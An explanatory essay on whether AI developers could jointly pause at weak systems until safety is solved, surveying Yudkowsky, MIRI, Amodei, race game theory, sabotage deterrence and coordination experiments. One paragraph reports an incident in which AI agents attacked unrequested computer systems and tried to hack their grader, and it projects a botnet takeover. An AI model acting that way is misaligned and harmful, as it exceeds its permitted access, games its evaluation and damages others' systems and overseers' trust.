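# Could all AI developers agree to slow down and solve safety on weak systems first?

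## The proposal and the argument against it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. None of these companies has a reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when no one can check what it does. Alignment failures have so far done limited damage. Many AI researchers think that a failure in a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, could lead to human extinction.

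One proposal is for all AI developers to work only with weak systems, meaning systems that could not cause a catastrophe even if their goals were wrong or their safeguards failed. Researchers would solve the safety problems on these systems, and nobody would build anything stronger until the solutions were ready.

There is a good case for this. Engineers learn from failures, and people would survive a failure in a weak system and be able to study it. The deadline in AI comes from competition between developers, so it goes away if they all stop. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the long AI policy essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that if humanity waits until it can build advanced AI safely, almost everyone still gets the rewards later, whereas rushing could lose them for good. He grants that slower cures for disease are a real drawback of waiting.

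### Forms of restraint

Models improve when developers use more compute (the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running AI) and when researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Recently AI has also begun to speed up this progress. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

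People who want to restrain AI development mean different things by it. A halt, or pause, stops the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. A capability cap limits how capable models can be and leaves developers free below that limit. Drafters often write the cap as a FLOP threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Pacing slows capability improvements without stopping them, and Amodei is explicit that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The proposal to stay with weak systems is a cap that lasts until safety research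 has succeeded, and it demands far more than pacing does.

Another proposal is the conditional pause, in which a company commits to stop if the other leading developers verifiably stop too. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that this commitment is simply easier to get than a unilateral pause, even though it requires nothing of a company until the others stop. A company that makes the commitment must later judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and why, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Irving defends a limited unilateral pause, in which one company stops on its own terms, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows.

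### What developers would build instead

Aguirre calls the AI that would remain "tool AI" and defines it by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system high in all three is full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Aguirre would forbid, along with anything beyond it. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very able. A small language model is general but not very autonomous or intelligent. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, is superhuman at that game but can do nothing else. Systems that combine two of the properties would remain available but would take much more effort to manage.

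Aguirre's test is whether people keep control of the key decisions. Where a tool acts alone, its makers must offer a guarantee, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proof will eventually supply such guarantees, for example that a human can always shut a program down. He expects that stopping short of AGI would lose "surprisingly little", because biologists and physicists with strong tools could do much of what people want from AGI. He gives "a clear...maybe" on whether society could manage the tools themselves, referring to systems about as powerful as the best ones at the time he wrote.

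*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design, a "Scientist AI" that could be highly intelligent but would have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to both stages of current training, in which models learn to imitate people and are then rewarded for getting results. A Scientist AI's only training signal would be how well it explains what it observes. They see three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions of less trustworthy AI agents before they happen, and helping researchers build smarter AI safely. The third use would suit a waiting period well.

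The design has since advanced, at least in theory. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal safety case from LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. Training never rewards the system for the effects its answers have on the world. To do serious harm, the system would have to coordinate dishonesty across many answers, and nothing in its training pushes it towards that. The proof rests on assumptions that LawZero proposes to test by experiment, and it does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. Such an agent would be easy to build. Bengio and colleagues describe a loop in which someone asks the system what to do to reach a goal, does it, feeds back what happened, and asks again. A safe design therefore helps only if people choose not to misuse it or turn it into an unsafe agent.

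Neither proposal settles what counts as a weak system, and a system's abilities can be uneven. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems were already superhuman at some things, such as handling 200 languages, while lagging at others. They doubt there will be a definite "AGI moment" and expect risk to climb steadily as particular skills, such as hacking and persuasion, improve. A model that can't run a shop could still be good at hacking the shop's computers. Access matters too, since the same model can do far more harm with an internet connection than in a sealed test environment.

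The number of AI agents working together matters as well. Amodei's example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is roughly right, the most capable systems of late 2026 are close to the limit of what anyone could call weak. In 2022, developers could have stayed with weak systems by not building stronger ones, but before long they might also have to withdraw products they already sell.

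A FLOP threshold avoids some of these problems by measuring the compute used in training instead of the resulting model's capabilities. But algorithms improve, so the strongest model that can be trained under a fixed threshold gets more capable every year, and regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Near the top, he wrote that he saw no way for humanity to retreat together to safe, weak problems. His argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some without accepting others.

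Researchers can fail as often as they like with systems that are too weak to kill them. Yudkowsky argues that at some level of capability an unaligned system will kill everyone, which is irreversible, so the first attempt at that level has to work. This claim is about systems that do not exist yet, and nobody can test it directly without running that risk.

The next premise is that AI capability spreads, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others would be able to. Some evidence supports this premise. Fortune (2025) reported an argument by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, that the top models were clustering around similar scores and that companies kept leapfrogging each other. Sacks found this reassuring because it meant that no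 single AI was pulling far ahead of the rest. But the same pattern supports Yudkowsky's premise, since it means that several developers reach each level at nearly the same time. Barnett and Scher observe, however, that frontier training in 2025 needed many thousands of advanced chips, which limits the number of possible builders, though they add that this could change.

Yudkowsky then points out that if a careful developer builds a weak, harmless system and announces that it is safe, a careless rival still builds a dangerous one six months later. It is hard to dispute that weak systems don't stop the rival directly, but whether they could help indirectly is an open question. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will agree on global rules more easily if they can have most of the benefits of AI safely. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of indirect help. He argues, for instance, that using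 language models to improve public debate would be pleasant but would not stop the careless rival.

Yudkowsky argues that if all the leading developers held back at once, they would only delay the time limit, because improving chips and algorithms let actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power build AGI. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. How fast the limit would approach under partial restraint is an empirical question. A delay of thirty years might be all that safety research needs, but a delay of one year might achieve very little.

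If restraint only delays the threat, someone has to remove it. Yudkowsky concluded that the first developer with aligned AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building unaligned AGI. His placeholder example was destroying all the world's AI chips, which he said he did not recommend. A system able to do anything on that scale is inherently dangerous, so developers cannot avoid having to align a dangerous system.

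This looks like the weakest part of the argument. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had named a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform, and that if people could solve the problem without powerful AI, they would not need to wait for it. He said they cannot solve it because other actors of about the same strength do not want it solved. But those actors can change their minds. A treaty would also prevent others from building dangerous AI, and it requires no AI.

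His remaining premise concerns what researchers can learn from weak systems. Alignment methods that work at a safe level must keep working after a large jump in capability, and some problems may not show up before the jump. For example, an AI must be capable of deceiving its operators before it can behave well in order to deceive them. Amodei, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models a gold mine. Few systems may therefore be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be informative. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether findings from smaller models hold in larger ones.

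Yudkowsky also says that the trouble is having a time limit and a single critical try together, though either one alone would still be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Waiting with weak systems deals with the time limit, but developers would still have only one critical try at the end.

### MIRI's turn to a halt

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now campaigns for an international halt, which at first seems to contradict all this. According to a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), it worked mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. It changed course in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. Its policy goal was an agreement between the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. As a fallback, it wanted an "off switch", the legal and technical means to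 impose a halt later.

MIRI gave two reasons in the update: it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had turned out to be more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI still thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than anything else.

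The exception in the 2022 argument reconciles the two positions. Yudkowsky had denied that restraint by the leading developers would be enough if everyone else carried on, but granted that a worldwide stop to hardware and software progress would be. MIRI's halt is an attempt to achieve that stop through governments. The estimate of what governments might do changed, while the views about the technology stayed much the same. By 2025, *The Problem*, a MIRI statement by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, listed among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. The 2022 argument implies that a voluntary agreement among AI companies would fail, but not that every agreement would.

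MIRI's plan still differs from the proposal in what people would do during the wait. According to the strategy update, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Others at MIRI are more hopeful about research. A reader who commented on the update was also more hopeful, writing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem and that a solution within ten years seemed possible.

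Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compare the halt with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. Under Light-Touch, companies carry on with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025. Under Threat of Sabotage, states keep one another's AI projects slow by threatening to disrupt them. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. "Bad lock-in" means harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

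| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher regard only the halt as acceptable, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that conclusion. But the ratings apply to a halt that exists and works. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

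Aguirre arrives at a similar list by reasoning about how races end. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he gives four possible outcomes: agreement or outside force stops the race, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks no participant can stop alone, because each expects the others to rush ahead. Peacefully ending a race between companies would take government intervention, and ending one between countries would take unprecedented international coordination.

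### Slower, or not at all

Others who share much of MIRI's worry want something less than a halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building stronger systems, but slowly. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check what they do. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he calls the slowdown the least bad plan he knows of, and he thinks the economy might still double in size every year under it.

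Amodei wants to pace AI development but opposes pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. He wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In his first essay he estimated that even one or two extra years, if developers spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI thinks the same work might take decades, and this difference explains much of their disagreement over whether to pace AI development or halt it.

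Sacks, who has since left the White House, opposes any slowdown. He argues for "permissionless innovation" with targeted measures against particular risks (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). He sees Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as an example of what happens while America builds approval gates that Beijing will not copy. During a dispute over limits on access to the most advanced American models, he wrote of the strategy of winning the race through innovation, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). If he is right that rivals would not reciprocate, restraint gives up the lead without improving safety. His case is weaker against a deal under which China also slows down, because slowing down would then no longer mean falling behind China.

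Inside the companies the mood had shifted by the middle of 2026. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no single lab can afford to brake alone. Whether they could brake together, stay with weak systems and come out with a solution depends on four conditions, all of which have to hold:

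1. The parties gain by agreeing. Each company and each government must prefer a world in which everyone holds back to one in which everyone races, and must not be tempted to race while the others wait.
2. Cheating can be detected. The others need to notice a secret project early enough to respond before it gives the cheater a decisive lead.
3. The agreement lasts long enough. It has to hold for as long as the safety research takes, whether that is Amodei's one or two years or MIRI's decades, while better chips and algorithms make it steadily easier to break.
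4. The safety work carries over to stronger systems. Methods that researchers develop on weak models must still work on the first model that is strong enough to be dangerous.

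## What formal models of a race predict

Developers gain by holding back together only if they fear a catastrophe enough to give up the chance of winning. Game theorists use payoff tables to study choices like this, in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The simplest version has two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries. Each decides once whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without seeing what the other decides.

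A philosophy teacher works through such a model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The model has two developers, A and B. If neither races, nothing changes and both get 0. A developer that races alone either wins at the other's expense or loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the chance of catastrophe is the same as when only one races. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a catastrophe is worth −90. The table gives A's average payoff at two levels of risk. B's payoffs mirror A's.

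| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if the risk is 5% | A's payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Race | Race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Hold back | Race | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, racing alone gives A a 95% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of −90, which averages 5 and beats the 0 from holding back. If B races, A still does better by racing (−4.5 instead of −14). B reasons the same way, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and end up with −4.5 although both would have preferred the 0 from both holding back.

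At a 20% risk, A no longer wants to race alone, because its payoff would be −10 instead of 0. But if B races, A still prefers to race, since the danger exists anyway and A would rather win. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. It has two equilibria, or outcomes where neither side gains by changing its choice alone: both hold back, or both race.

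The game changes when the believed risk exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. With the numbers above, the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the risk is far above 50%, because a country that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has an aligned superintelligence. The formula gives a threshold of 50% or more only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

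The penalty for losing does not appear in the formula, but it affects how much trust A needs. At a 20% risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the penalty is 20 instead of 10, that threshold rises to 55%. At a 12% risk, just past the crossover, the threshold is 81% even with the original penalty. So developers can all prefer joint restraint and still race because they do not trust one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, thinks a treaty would be unstable because "breakout", a secret or sudden return to forbidden development, is too easy. His objection is about trust, so it still applies in an assurance game.

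Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states a trust dilemma for a similar reason. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, a race is more likely to end in a war between great powers or a loss of control.

### Speed, lead and timing

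Governments may choose between speeds instead of between racing and stopping. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added risk. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

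(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > c

where F is the value of getting AGI first, S the value of getting it second, and x the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. Suppose F is 100, S is 20 and x is 20%. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the added risk costs each country less than 24, both accelerate. If it costs more, they are in an assurance game. Sharing the benefits with the loser also helps. If S rises to 60, the gain from accelerating falls to 12, so a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough.

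Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In most repeated games, players cooperate because they expect retaliation if they cheat, but AGI ends this game. When AGI is probably many rounds away, a country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate too for a long time, which may leave both worse off. If AGI could arrive in the next round, a country can accelerate, win and never face retaliation. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain the earlier it starts. If recursive self-improvement has already begun, as Amodei believes, an agreement made now would be starting late.

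One side may also be ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before each state prefers to pause. They measure its cost in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equal states, a winner-takes-all prize and fairly predictable research, their formulas give these results:

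- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both move at the same pace. If the cost of a catastrophe is 2, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The rival prefers to race whatever the leader does, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. It would join a pause only if the cost were above about 3.6, so an agreement depends on how much the rival fears a catastrophe.

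Companies also may not know whether a rival has really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm profits from better technology, but the most advanced models endanger everyone. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't monitor each other perfectly, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping the others will quit first.

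### How much care racing teams take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which every team races. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

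A team that cuts its safety slightly has a slightly better chance of overtaking a rival, but also a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team cuts safety until the gain and the loss balance. With more teams, each is less likely to win without the extra risk, so it has less to lose by taking it.

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when capability ranges from 0 to 2. On the same scale, a team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions.

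| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. However, more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

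Surprisingly, having more information can make teams less careful. Teams that know nothing about their own strength can't tell whether cutting safety is worth the risk, so they are careful. A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut safety. When all teams know each other's strength, the leader's care depends on its lead over the next team. With enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead takes no risk.

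In this model, the developer with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a developer's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. At the values used in the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

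They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, when it had 40 itself. Better information might have prevented that race. But the United States sped up its satellite programme after the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that a close rival had just moved ahead.

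It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The leapfrogging Sacks described suggests a small lead has not mattered much so far. Recursive self-improvement could change that by letting a small lead grow quickly. In that case, close rivals who can see each other's progress would be in the most dangerous position in either model.

Neither model includes an agreement, so this result may not hold for one that relies on inspections, even though inspectors would reveal how close the parties are. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that when agreements are possible, states can use information to make their restraint depend on the other's. If the agreement collapses, the danger returns because the parties then know exactly how close the race is.

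### How long an agreement could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between two countries, one ahead of the other, to pause work on capabilities and continue safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long each country would prefer to comply. The numbers are for an illustrative scenario, and several are estimates from the AI Futures Project.

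The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At the start, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower soon has little left to copy and must close the rest of the gap with its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

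If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. If diffusion is four times as large as own research, the catch-up time is about twice the original lead. A leader that pauses alone therefore has more time than its lead suggests, though the follower passes it eventually.

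When both countries pause, each worries that the other will secretly continue, which is called a breakout. The response window is the time a country has to act on a breakout before the other's advantage is decisive. For a breakout by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

The window shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Capabilities stay frozen, but both countries keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in the example. A secret programme that starts in the second year has far more compute than one that starts on the first day, so it covers the same gap faster.

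Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply or cheat. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and mutual racing is worth 1.0. If one country breaks out while the other holds back, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, the other country may detect the breakout in time and restart, in which case both get 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. A 32% chance of timely detection lowers the cheater's average payoff to 2.5, which removes the advantage over mutual restraint.

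That threshold is low, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Monitoring at this level protects the other side only if a country tempted to cheat calculates as Gan assumes.

A shorter window requires more intensive, and therefore costlier, monitoring to keep the same chance of timely detection. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by choosing restraint over racing. At Gan's assumed price, enough monitoring is worth its cost only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

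| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. The agreement stops being worthwhile earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart or if compute doubles every three months.

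The parties can also make the agreement last longer by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and verifying that it does. In Gan's example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The lower risk makes restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the parties can sustain cooperation through month 25.5.

Rivals that are more alike have less time to reach an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement between them can start at the assumed monitoring price, though one can at half that price. If the two are also equal in capability and a six-month lead would be decisive, they cannot agree at the assumed price. If a decisive lead would take 12 months, cooperation can be supported until month 12.4. This is discouraging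 for the leading American companies, whose models are often close in capability.

Even when the agreement is worthwhile, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race. A country that expects its rival to advance secretly gets 1.0 by advancing too. If it complies instead, it gets 1.0 only if it detects the rival's advance in time, and 0.6 otherwise. Monitoring makes cheating on a compliant partner unattractive, but it cannot make a country trust its partner to comply.

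The dates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the scenario's own simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% risk instead, the countries gain so little from restraint that the agreement ends almost at once. Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive in itself. In the main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after its scheduled restart, so a follower that cared only about reaching that level first would gain nothing by cheating.

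The general point about compute does not depend on these dates. Safety research on weak systems could take decades to succeed, but under Gan's assumptions a growing stock of chips ends cooperation within about three years. So a long wait would also need limits on compute, or monitoring that becomes cheaper as the window shrinks. This fits the exception in Yudkowsky's argument, which required hardware progress to stop as well as software progress.

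### Sabotage as an alternative to agreement

States might also restrain one another through threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively pursued dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could covertly degrade its training runs, attack its data centres through computer networks or, at the extreme, bomb them.

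The rivals have a reason to act whether the state loses control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which would let it dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so they believe MAIM already describes the major powers' situation. They doubt that voluntary pauses by companies could end the competition between states. Their proposal also answers Ash's point that nobody can retaliate against a finished superintelligence, because the rivals strike before anyone finishes it.

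The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. No obvious line separates an ordinary AI project from a bid for dominance, so a state might misjudge what its rival is doing and attack. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war in this scenario as high when they compared strategies. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping deterrence stable would take care. They want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

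These measures would reduce the danger, but they require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace. A state that opens its data centres to a rival has already accepted one of the hardest parts of a treaty. Deterrence may also not last. Gan cites an argument by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that technological advances can end it, for instance if a state finds a way to protect or hide its project. Sabotage also only delays superintelligence, and unless the states agree on what to do with the delay, nobody has to spend it on safety research.

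### Assumed payoffs and single actors

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for national survival and strategic control, and these values help determine every date in the example. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same view of the risks and rewards, but people disagree widely about them. If two governments disagreed as much as Yudkowsky and Sacks do, one would be playing an assurance game and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

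The value of winning is also uncertain. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Leaders who think this way would accept a much higher risk than their citizens might. Researchers can use the models to test how much the result depends on inputs like this one, but not to estimate the inputs themselves.

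These models also treat each state or company as a single person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that having to think about the next presidential election may lead an American government away from the country's long-term interest. A president could want a pause and fail to impose it on the companies, or sign an agreement that a successor abandons. Staff who want their company to slow down may not have the authority to make that decision.

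Even with the right payoffs, an assurance game has one equilibrium in which everyone holds back and another in which everyone races. Which one the players reach also depends on what they expect of each other, and researchers have to watch people play to find that out.

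## How people act in coordination experiments, and what they say in surveys

Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of choice, mostly in experiments about climate change. They give a group of players real money, and the group must give up some of it to avoid a disaster that would cost every player more, but each player would prefer the others to pay.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

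Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an influential version of this experiment in 2008. Six students received €40 each and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise they faced a known risk of losing it all. When the risk was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

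A fair share was €20. At a 10% risk, a player who paid nothing kept €36 on average, so paying was a bad deal. Restraint is also a bad deal in the payoff tables when developers think a catastrophe is unlikely. At a 90% risk, half of the groups failed, even though a player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20 and one who paid nothing in a failed group kept €4 on average.

Those students knew exactly how much money was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much players knew about this threshold. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student €31, of which €11 could be spent on poker chips representing emissions cuts. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05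 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

With a threshold of 150 chips, a fair share cost €6, far less than the loss it prevented. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. Some groups knew the threshold was 150, while others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely.

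| Threshold | Groups that were sure to avoid the disaster | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version bought enough chips for at least a 30% chance of escape. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one group out of thirty had any chance of escape, and its chance was 7%.

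Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden drop between the second row and the third. Suppose a group has bought 150 chips and the threshold is somewhere from 145 to 155. One more chip lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. To the student who buys it, that is worth a tenth of €15, or €1.50, and the chip costs only €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back. If the range is 140 to 160, the same chip lowers the risk by 5 points, which is worth €0.75, so a selfish student doesn't buy it. The group would still gain, because the chip is worth €0.75 to each of its ten members. Cooperation can survive if the range is no wider than

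X / (c − b)

where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c the price of an expensive chip and b what the chip pays back to its buyer. Here the limit is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Below it the students are in an assurance game, and above it they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

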